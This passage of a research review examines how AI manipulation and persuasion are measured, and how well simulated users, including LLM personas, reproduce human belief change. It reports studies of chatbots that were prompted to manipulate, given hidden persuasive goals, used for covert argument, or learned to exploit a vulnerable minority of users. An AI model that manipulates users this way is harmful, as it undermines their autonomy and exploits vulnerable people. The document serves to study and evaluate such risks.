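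Telling a model to manipulate people can therefore make it more effective. The researchers conclude only that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy. They did not count tactics in the investment and health conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent tactics caused the differences there.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people or institutions around the person. These correlations are exploratory, and the causation could run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

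In the policy experiment, an audit that counted only tactics would have rated the tactics model more than three times as bad as the goal-only model, although the two had about the same effect on people. It could also have made the goal-only model look nearly harmless, even though 46% of the people who disagreed with that model changed sides. Counting tactics is still useful if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues believe, but it cannot show how many people a chatbot would influence.

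Measuring efficacy in one group of people does not show what would happen in another. Results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) also cautions, in Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### The same model with simulated participants

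Akbulut and colleagues also had language models play the participants in policy conversations, with instructions specifying how much each participant knew about the topic and how strongly they resisted advice.

| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions to use tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Model with only a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

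Both models used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real people. The ratio between the models changed much less. The first used tactics in 3.4 times as many replies as the second with real people, and in 2.9 times as many with simulated ones. This supports using simulated users to compare models, but not to predict how often a tactic will appear in real conversations.

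Akbulut and colleagues think the rates differed because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Part of the difference may also be that the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no real people were involved. SIM-VAIL has no matching set of conversations with real patients, so nobody knows whether its rates are inflated in the same way.

### Persuasion that may or may not be manipulation

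Some of the strongest evidence that AI is persuasive comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

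Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, and among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

These results don't show that the AI manipulated anybody. The researchers had instructed it to persuade people on policy mainly by giving them information, and someone who changes their mind after learning relevant facts has reasoned well. But believing an invented statistic may change a person's opinion just as much. The average shift includes both kinds of change, so it can't show how much of the AI's persuasion came from manipulation.

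The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

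Akbulut and colleagues did not count false factual claims among their eight tactics, so a chatbot could persuade people with invented statistics, delivered in a calm and friendly way, and still have a propensity score near zero. To detect this, an audit would have to check the chatbot's facts as well as its tone. Researchers working with real people could also tell participants afterwards which claims were false and measure whether they change their minds back.

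## How well hand-written user models match measured human behaviour

Researchers who simulate users usually justify an update rule by citing a related experiment or an older model, then choose the parameter values themselves. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, judge this practice by the standards of laboratory research. They argue that the designs vary too much for anyone to combine the results, and that papers often report too little for others to repeat the work.

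Their main example is four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content. Two of the papers attribute the narrowing to the recommender's feedback loop. The other two attribute it to users' own preferences, and one of these found that recommendations can prevent it. But some of the four papers measure how much one person's choices narrow over time, while others measure how similar different people's choices become. A recommender could plausibly keep each person's choices varied while making different people's choices more similar, so the papers may not disagree.

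Winecoff and colleagues also spent months reproducing one of the four. It paired users with similar tastes and measured whether a recommender made their choices more alike than an ideal recommender would. The original study paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes, while Winecoff and colleagues first paired them by their true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. Both methods are reasonable, but they gave different results. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but two common types of algorithm made them less alike when users were paired by true tastes.

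Winecoff and colleagues acknowledge that an unrealistic simulation can still isolate a cause. Predicting what will happen in the real world also requires calibrating the simulation against measurements of what it represents. In the 1950s, for example, US Army engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated it with measurements from the bay before using it to test a proposed dam. Few simulated users have been calibrated in a comparable way.

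It helps to distinguish three levels of support for a rule:

- A *plausible* rule resembles something researchers have observed. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation factor is plausible because one Twitter experiment found a backlash among Republicans.
- A *fitted* rule has numbers that someone chose to match data on real people.
- A *predictive* rule forecasts data that played no part in the fitting, and does so better than a simple alternative such as "nobody changes".

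A good fit is weak evidence for a rule, because different rules can match the same data. For example, if a user at 0.2 sees content at 0.9 and moves to 0.27, plain averaging fits the move with a weight of 0.1 on the content, and anchored averaging fits it with a slightly higher weight. The two rules give different predictions for where the user will be after fifty showings and whether the user will drift back afterwards, so only a longer study could distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues tested their learned model of preference change on histories it had not seen, but those histories also came from simulated users.

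When no data can show whether a rule is right, researchers can still vary it. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) proposes mapping how a result responds as an assumption changes. If the result holds across the plausible range, getting the assumption exactly right matters less. The result is tentative if a modest change reverses it, as happened with the pairing of users.

### Do people average what they hear?

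Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested whether averaging or Bayesian reasoning better described how people learn from others. They ran lab experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Each participant received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true and guessed. Over several rounds, participants then saw the guesses of their contacts in a small network and guessed again.

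A DeGroot learner in this experiment goes with the majority of the latest guesses. A Bayesian learner infers what information led to each guess. Suppose three people who can all see each other's guesses start with the wrong answer, and each also sees the guess of one outside contact who has the right answer. Each of the three counts three wrong guesses, including their own, against one right guess, so if they are DeGroot learners they stay wrong forever. A Bayesian in the group would realise that the other two members' repeated guesses contain little new information, and that an outsider who never changes their guess may have good reasons.

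Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated the mixture of the two types that best explained the guesses. The Bayesian share was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. These results support simulations that use averaging fairly well, but the large difference between the two groups is a reason not to give every simulated user the same rule.

The estimate shows only which of two rules fits better, not that nine villagers in ten actually average. The task also had a correct answer and no connection to anyone's politics or identity. Because participants chose between two possibilities, the experiment cannot show that someone who reads an article moves a tenth of the way towards its position.

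Other experiments support the finding that people fail to allow for repeated information. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) found that seeing more people's guesses improved accuracy when those guesses did not share a common social source, and it cites earlier work in which people neglected such overlaps even in simple settings. A recommender could exploit this neglect. Suppose a user whose opinion is 0.2 sees posts from four accounts at 0.9, all repeating one article. If the user weights all five opinions equally, they move to 0.76. If they instead treated the four posts as one source, with the same weight as their own opinion, they would move only to 0.55. A simulation in which the user hears from only one source leaves out this kind of influence.

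In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a meal, which are closer to opinions on a scale. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network in which one person had far more influence, or a control group, and compared each person's first answer with their later ones. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates became more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

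The simplest DeGroot model does not predict that improvement. If everyone has the same number of contacts and gives them all the same weight, individual estimates converge but the group's average never moves. The average can improve if people with better estimates revise them less, which is how Becker and colleagues explain their result. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 150, for an average of 120. If the first moves a fifth of the way to that average and the third moves four fifths, the new guesses are 96, 120 and 126, and the average falls to 114, closer to the true answer.

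A modeller who gives users random weights therefore leaves out a pattern that protected these groups. That pattern may not protect anyone on political questions, where stubborn people are not necessarily well informed. A recommender that shows everybody the same content also holds the central position in the network, and influence from that position made estimates worse.

### Confidence limits or like-minded contacts?

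Bounded-confidence models need a confidence limit for each user. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this limit in *Change my Mind*, using 20 months of posts by about 1.09 million users on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. A text classifier scored each post from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump), and a user's opinion for a month was the average score of their posts that month.

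To find a user's confidence limit, the researchers sorted the people that user had exchanged comments with, from the nearest opinion to the most distant. They averaged in these opinions one at a time and stopped where the result came closest to the user's real score the next month. The limit was the difference in opinion between the user and the last person included.

For example, a user at 0.50 might have contacts at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Averaging the user's value with the first contact's gives 0.525, averaging that result with the second's gives about 0.61, and averaging that with the third's gives about 0.76.

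| User's score the next month | Nearest prediction | Estimated confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

This method assigns a limit to every user with enough data, whether or not they have one. The user in the last row moved away from all three contacts, which cannot happen under bounded confidence, but the procedure still classifies them as close-minded. Similarly, a user who moved to 0.75 because of a newspaper article would get a limit of 0.40, as if a Reddit contact had persuaded them.

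Most estimated limits were below 0.2, low enough for a simulated population to split. Each user's limit also stayed fairly stable from month to month, as a personal trait would, although stable contacts could also explain this. The researchers could not estimate a limit for 40–50% of users each month, mainly the less active ones. The opinion scores are also noisy. The classifier was correct about 83% of the time on forums with a known leaning, and about 30–40% of users changed political category from one month to the next. Few Americans change their politics that often, so much of the movement probably reflects what people happened to write about.

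Luan and colleagues used no update rule in their 2026 study of opinion homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others who think alike. They compared each user's contacts in the Reddit data and two sets of Twitter data with contacts drawn at random. In the Reddit and Twitter reply networks, the range of opinions among a user's contacts was about 0.6 standard deviations narrower than among random contacts, a moderate difference.

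They also ran a stricter test, drawing the random contacts from a range as wide as the user's real one. On Reddit, 55–58% of users were closer, on average, to their real contacts than to the random ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was generally above 60% in Twitter networks based on who follows whom. The tendency is real, but Reddit users are far from being split into separate camps.

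Luan and colleagues say that such data cannot show why a user has only like-minded contacts. The user may ignore everyone else, few people with other views may be around, or the platform's algorithm may hide them. The data also cannot show whether a reply is an attack. They add that the earlier analysis of the Reddit data gave only limited support to the idea that opinions change as bounded confidence predicts. Two of them, Pansanella and Rossetti, had worked on that analysis.

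To separate a confidence limit from a mere preference for similar company, somebody other than the participant has to choose what the participant sees.

| Measurement | If people ignore distant opinions | If people only choose similar contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts compared with chance | More similar | More similar |
| When the similarity appears | Partly after contact begins | Before contact begins |
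| Response to a nearby opinion, assigned at random | Moves towards it | Moves towards it |
| Response to a distant opinion, assigned at random | No change | Moves towards it |

The network data cover only the first row. Takács and colleagues' experiment with Dutch students is relevant to the last row. The students changed their opinions more when the other opinion was further from their own. This is evidence against a shared limit beyond which people stop responding, at least in a single polite exchange. It doesn't rule out limits for some people, because averaging over many students would hide individual cut-offs. A better study would show each person opinions at many randomly chosen distances, on several topics, and look for the distance at which that person stops responding.

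The difference matters a great deal for steering, because a recommender controls what people see. If people only prefer the company of similar people, the recommender can show them content far from their own views, and could still steer them without escalating in small steps.

### Fifty comics in half an hour

For utility-based users, a more basic question is whether people's preferences change at all during repeated recommendation. Many recommenders use bandit algorithms, which try several options, track how well each one does and choose the best one more and more often. The classic versions assume a person's average enjoyment of each option stays fixed.

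Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested the assumption that preferences are fixed on paid online workers, 316 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person read 50 comics from five series and rated every comic from 1 to 9. In the key comparison, 40 people saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so fixed preferences would have produced about the same average ratings.

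The table gives the average rating under rotation minus the average rating under blocks.

| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Lighter readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |
| Political, liberal | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |

Among all participants, the differences were statistically significant for the family series and both political series. Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences can change even within half an hour.

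This supports giving simulated users some kind of update rule, but not any particular one. If mere exposure were the main effect, ten comics in a row from one series should have raised its ratings, but overall they lowered them. The results from daily readers fit mere exposure better. Nobody asked the participants a week later which series they liked, so the lower ratings could come from boredom or fatigue without any lasting change in taste, particularly since a block puts a whole series into one part of a long session.

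The contrast between daily and lighter readers is interesting but uncertain, because each cell compares two groups of only 16 to 23 people. If a few generous raters landed in one group by chance, they would shift all five series in the same direction, which is the pattern in the table. This would not explain why the gap among lighter readers widened during the session. The paper's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat ratings by the same person as independent.

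The study also gives a reason to doubt response rules in which a rating reveals what a person values. About 90% of the time, participants recognised comics they had read, but they remembered whether they had rated a comic 5 or higher only about 70% of the time. The people who chose their own comics did not give the highest ratings, yet they were the most likely to say afterwards that the selection had captured their preferences. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

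### Do small influences add up?

In a simulation, a recommender changes users a little at each step, and these changes add up over hundreds of steps. Researchers rarely specify how long a step lasts. This makes a plain averaging model almost impossible to refute, because its weight affects only how fast users change. If an experiment finds no change after three months, a modeller can choose a smaller weight and predict the same large change after ten years. A useful test therefore has to check whether the influence accumulates and whether it lasts after users stop seeing the content.

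The largest experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one, reducing like-minded content had no detectable effect on attitudes. In another, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

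*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a YouTube-style site built for the study, with real YouTube videos and either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. However, the exposures were short, and the paper notes that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

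In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 election campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down volunteers' feeds for ten days changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the tone of political content may matter more than which side it comes from, whereas most simulated users respond only to the content's position on a political scale.

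*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment from 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political views more conservative, but switching others the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off.

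This asymmetry complicates the results from Facebook and Instagram. Those experiments took an algorithm away from people who had used it for years. If its influence persists through the accounts people follow, removing it for three months would have little effect even if introducing it had a large one. The simulated users in the opinion models don't follow accounts, so they cannot show this kind of lasting influence.

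### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of slow persuasion by a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

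| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Participants changed their minds in the open conversation, and the questionnaire detected it. Stubborn participants or a poor questionnaire are therefore unlikely to explain the weak result for covert argument.

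The result may have a simpler explanation. The chatbot argued only when the topic arose naturally, and people may not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. In that case, the experiment mainly shows how rarely such a chatbot gets a chance to persuade anyone. That still matters for judging the risk, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. But a company could design a chatbot that raises the subject itself, which the experiment didn't test. The chatbot also didn't learn its behaviour from a reward, so the experiment tested what covert persuasion achieves but not whether a system that learned from a reward would find a better method.

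Whether a year of this would have produced a large shift depends on how quickly the influence fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on British participants remained a month later. As a rough illustration, we can assume that each month of covert argument adds the same amount and that 40% of any earlier shift survives each month.

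| Assumption | After eight weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.034 | 0.22 | Keeps growing |
| 60% fades each month | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both assumptions fit the eight-week result exactly. With fading, the shift has nearly reached its maximum by the end of the experiment. Without fading, the covert chatbot would shift opinions as much as the single open conversation after about 85 weeks. Measuring opinions every two weeks, and again after the chatbot stopped, would help distinguish the two assumptions, but effects this small would require a very large sample.

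The fading fits anchored averaging better than plain averaging, but the usual anchor doesn't fit well either. It pulls a person back by the same fraction in every period, so if 42% of an effect survives one month, only about 1% should survive five. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on AI and human persuaders, about 15% remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ in their AI models and participants and the later estimate is small, but it suggests that people lose most of a persuasive effect quickly and keep the rest for a long time. A modeller could represent this by letting the anchor move a little after each exposure, which would allow small influences to add up.

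### Slow change and small groups

These experiments all report averages, and an average near zero can hide large effects. In the comics study, the order of the gag comics seemed to matter little overall because daily and lighter readers reacted in opposite directions. If that contrast is real, a single update rule fitted to the average would not describe either group.

An effect on a vulnerable minority is even easier to miss. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that about 3% of people moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, which would be much more worrying. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit a group that made up 2% of its users. If covert persuasion moved 2% of people by a full standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people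 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would lower that number, but probably not to the size of most experiments.

Anyone who argues that an average hides a minority of people who respond differently should be able to say who those people are, because the possibility of such a minority is not evidence that it exists. Researchers could then recruit them directly, for example by studying people who use a chatbot for hours a day or who report having few other sources of advice. Such people may be less likely to join an ordinary survey experiment, which is another reason its average may not apply to them.

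Experiments that change one person's feed at a time also leave everyone else's unchanged. If a platform changed the feed for all its users, each person would also hear from friends whose feeds had changed, and politicians and news outlets might change what they post. The opinion models can represent the influence of friends, which is one of the better reasons to keep using them. To test this effect, a platform would have to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other and compare how opinions move in each.

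## Whether language models change their minds as people do

An LLM-simulated user has no written rule for updating beliefs that researchers can inspect. Researchers can only give the model a description of a person and something to read, ask what that person now believes, and compare the answer with those of real people who read the same material.

The comparison matters most for measuring efficacy. If an LLM-simulated user changes its stated opinion more easily than a person would, a test will overstate how much a chatbot can change people's opinions. If the simulated user responds to different things than people do, the test may also rank chatbots in the wrong order.

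### One participant, one simulated twin

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made the comparison person by person. They surveyed 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, and rated the statement again, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings in total. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

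Six language models then simulated every participant. Each model received the participant's demographic details, personality test results, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, along with the same three comments. It had to predict the second rating and the ranking.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | p-value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.90 |
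| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.752 | 0.82 |

Pohl and colleagues ran six tests, so they required a p-value below about 0.008. By that standard, only Llama showed a statistically significant bias in one direction. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest mean absolute error, which is the typical distance between a prediction and the person's real rating. If a model's prediction is one step too high for one person and one step too low for another, its average difference is 0 and its mean absolute error is 1.

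Errors can also cancel out between groups. For each statement, half of the participants saw the opposite wording. On universal basic income, support among Gemini's simulated users fell by 0.54 with the favourable wording and by 0.05 with the opposing one. Among real people, it fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. The average drops, about 0.3 for the simulated users and 0.4 for real people, look close, but the wording had a large effect on the simulated users and hardly any on real people.

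A mean absolute error of 0.64 on a five-point scale may be no better than forecasting that nobody changes their rating, because people often don't move at all after reading three comments. A predictive model should beat this no-change forecast, whose error equals the average size of people's changes. If, hypothetically, 60% of people kept their rating, 25% moved one step, 10% moved two and 5% moved three, the no-change forecast would have an error of 0.60, lower than that of any of the six models. These hypothetical percentages would match the standard deviation of 0.87 that Pohl and colleagues measured in the size of people's changes.

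### Small steps towards the middle

For all six models, the distribution of final ratings differed significantly from the human one. The models mostly gave more neutral ratings and fewer extreme ones than people did. They also changed their ratings more often, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues suggest that mentioning the option to change in the prompt may encourage a change, though they didn't test this.

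The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to people's rankings. The average correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to prefer the same comments whichever participant it was playing.

Because of this lack of variety, a test with simulated users could miss manipulation that targets particular users and exaggerate how widely a single tactic works. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target some users because their feedback differed from other users'. If simulated users all find the same arguments convincing, a system has little reason to treat them differently, and a tactic that works on one will probably work on most of them.

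Adding biographical detail doesn't solve the problem. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality results or both from three of the models' prompts and found no consistent effect on accuracy. These attributes also did little to predict which real people would change their opinions. A person's first opinion, the topic and their familiarity with it were better predictors.

The models may also have seen these Reddit comments, and people's reactions to them, during training. Pohl and colleagues point out that this would make the models look more human than they are. Some of the apparent successes could therefore come from memorized training data, though the failures are probably real.

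### Who supplies the starting opinion

The main test gave each model the participant's first rating. When the models instead had to predict that rating from the rest of the persona, all six produced too few strong opinions. The final ratings they based on these predictions differed significantly from people's in every case.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems when they used twelve open models to repeat an earlier experiment with people. The original participants rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could change their own before choosing whom to follow. The models played 341 of these participants for three rounds each, a total of 1,023 cases.

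The best model's first ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was simulating. On a scale from 0 to 4, people's belief in the statements averaged 2.25, compared with 1.45 for models that reason before answering. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising the false ones. If so, their greater knowledge made them worse at simulating people who believed those statements.

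The models also changed their ratings more than people did. To measure conformity, the researchers correlated each change with the gap between a participant's first rating and the average rating of the others they saw. The correlation was 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55. But the models started from their own first ratings, so their distances from the group differed from those of the real participants. The result therefore mixes errors in the starting opinion with errors in how the opinion changes.

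Pohl and colleagues worry that the same confusion affects any simulation with many rounds. Researchers may begin with real people's opinions, but from the second round onwards each simulated user starts from the model's previous answer. If that answer is slightly wrong, the next round has a less realistic starting point. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

A small bias could grow into a large error over repeated rounds. Suppose a person strongly agrees with a statement, scoring 2 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and would not change their mind. If the model moves its version of that person 10% closer to neutral in each round, the simulated user's score falls to 1.8 after one round, which few researchers would notice, but to 1.2 after five rounds and 0.7 after ten. Pohl and colleagues tested only a single round, so their data don't show whether errors accumulate like this.

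*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from longer exchanges. The researchers recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four, with each group discussing one of 107 topics. Over three rounds, every participant wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three. Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after the discussion. Language models then played the same people, starting from their real opinions.

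The models consistently made larger errors when they continued from their own earlier messages than when they continued from the real participants' messages. This supports the concern about drift, although three rounds are too few to show how drift develops over longer conversations.

The simulated groups also agreed too much. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among real people and 0.34 among users played by Llama-3.1-8B. The simulated users moved too far towards whatever their discussion partners believed. One real participant distrusted mainstream news throughout and still called it "very biased" in the last round, but the simulated version said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

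Training the model on other groups' discussions (fine-tuning) reduced the fall in private disagreement to 0.06, slightly smaller than the fall among people. The fine-tuned model also left the distrustful participant's opinion unchanged, but it still made errors in predicting individual changes.

Over more rounds, simulated users may return to the model's opinion instead of the person's. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 runs in which one or two LLM persuaders tried to influence a network of other LLMs for ten rounds. With one persuader, the network's average opinion generally moved towards the persuader's side. With two on opposite sides, the average ended close to the opinion the model gave without any persona or conversation. No people took part, so the study didn't measure how far this differs from human behaviour. But the result resembles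 anchored averaging with the wrong anchor, because a real person would have no reason to return to a language model's default opinion.

### A belief after every message

Before-and-after ratings cannot show when someone changed their mind during a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a platform called PersuasionTrace to measure this, described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). In most of their experiments, GPT-5 sent people four messages arguing against their initial view, and people reported their belief after each message.

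The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide 84 people into two groups after they had discussed with a chatbot whether social media make people stupid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in the first group moved by an average of only 0.04 in the chatbot's direction, while the 40 in the second moved by an average of 0.44. People in the second group typically made a large early move, drifted part of the way back and then settled.

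The two groups may not be two kinds of people, since the algorithm had to produce two groups and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved in total. The partial return is more informative because it happened while the chatbot was still arguing. Plain and anchored averaging can't reproduce it without an addition, such as arguments that become less persuasive or a user who thinks of objections.

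### A simulated user with written-down beliefs

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user whose beliefs researchers can read directly. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims in which a change in the probability of one affects the others. The claim that social media make people stupid, for example, is linked to others, including that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans and that digital literacy programmes reduce the harm.

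After every message from the persuader, the simulated user goes through three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. It scores each one for the direction it pushes in, its relevance to the linked claims, and its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility.
2. A formula adjusts the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

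In the second stage, an argument for the persuader's side multiplies the odds of a claim that helps that side by

1 + (*φ*/3) × *r* × *u*

where *φ* is the argument's rhetorical force for this particular user, *r* is its relevance to the claim, and *u* is how clearly it supports the persuader's side. Some users respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that feeds do or don't shorten attention spans, and hears a fully relevant argument with a force of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.8. The odds are multiplied by 1.24, which raises the user's belief from 50% to about 55%. The network then passes part of that change on to the main claim.

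How much this simulated user changes its mind depends on the language model's scores for relevance and rhetoric, so a vivid but empty story can sway a user who responds to emotion. The Bayesian user in Chandra and colleagues' study of flattering chatbots, by contrast, weighs messages purely as evidence.

The researchers compared this user with two ordinary LLM-simulated users. They told each to reply as the participant and report its current belief, and also gave one of them the list of linked claims.

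| User | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Replay error | Extra movement under bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary LLM | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 |
| LLM with linked claims | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | Not measured |

### What the human-likeness score can show

The scores in the first column came from GPT-5.4, which read each conversation together with the user's belief reports and judged how human the user seemed. It found the Bayesian user and real people about equally convincing, and the small gap between their scores was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.4 did not compare the simulated user's beliefs with those of a matched person, so the scores don't show that people's beliefs would have moved in the same way.

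The gap between the Bayesian and ordinary users could also come partly from their different writing instructions. The Bayesian user had detailed instructions to keep its replies short and natural, concede some points and push back on others, but the ordinary user had none. A fairer test would give both users the same ones, or show the judge only the belief reports. Moore and colleagues could also check whether simulated users with higher scores more accurately predict how real people's beliefs change.

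The replay error is closer to a direct test. For each person in the social media discussion, the researchers gave the simulated users the same starting beliefs and measured how far their final beliefs and belief changes were from the person's. The Bayesian user's advantage almost disappears on this measure, with an error only 0.0025 lower than the ordinary LLM's. The data cover a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal".

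All three simulated users had lower errors than the human reference, which used other people with similar starting beliefs. This doesn't show that they behave more like people than other people do, because a simulated user can also have a low error if it varies less than real people. Suppose that people with the same starting beliefs are equally likely to move by 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A simulated user that always moves by 0.2 is wrong by 0.13 on average, while another person drawn at random from the same population is wrong by 0.18. Despite its lower error, that simulated user would miss anyone who is unusually easy to manipulate.

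### A persuader with no arguments

The last column of the table is the most relevant to manipulation tests. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that repeats the same sentence every turn, saying that the proposition is true or that it is false. They measured how far each simulated user moved, in either direction, in response to this persuader, and subtracted how far it moved in response to GPT-5. The ordinary LLM moved 0.076 further for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. In an extreme case, an LLM-simulated user started at 0.03 on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet. It stayed at 0.03 when GPT-5 tried to persuade it, but moved to 0.92 in response to the repeated sentence.

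The naive persuader moved the Bayesian user less than GPT-5 did, largely because of how the Bayesian user was designed. Under its scoring instructions, a mere assertion doesn't count as logic, and the repeated sentence contains no emotional appeal or claim to expertise. The sentence therefore has a rhetorical force close to 0, and the formula multiplies the odds by about 1. If every statement had the same force, repetition would move the Bayesian user too. The ordinary LLM's reaction is more of a discovery, since nobody told it to be swayed by bare assertion.

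No human participants faced the naive persuader, so it isn't certain how people would react. Most would probably be unmoved or irritated. But the illusory truth effect, on which Krueger and colleagues based their simulated news readers, suggests that repetition may have some influence.

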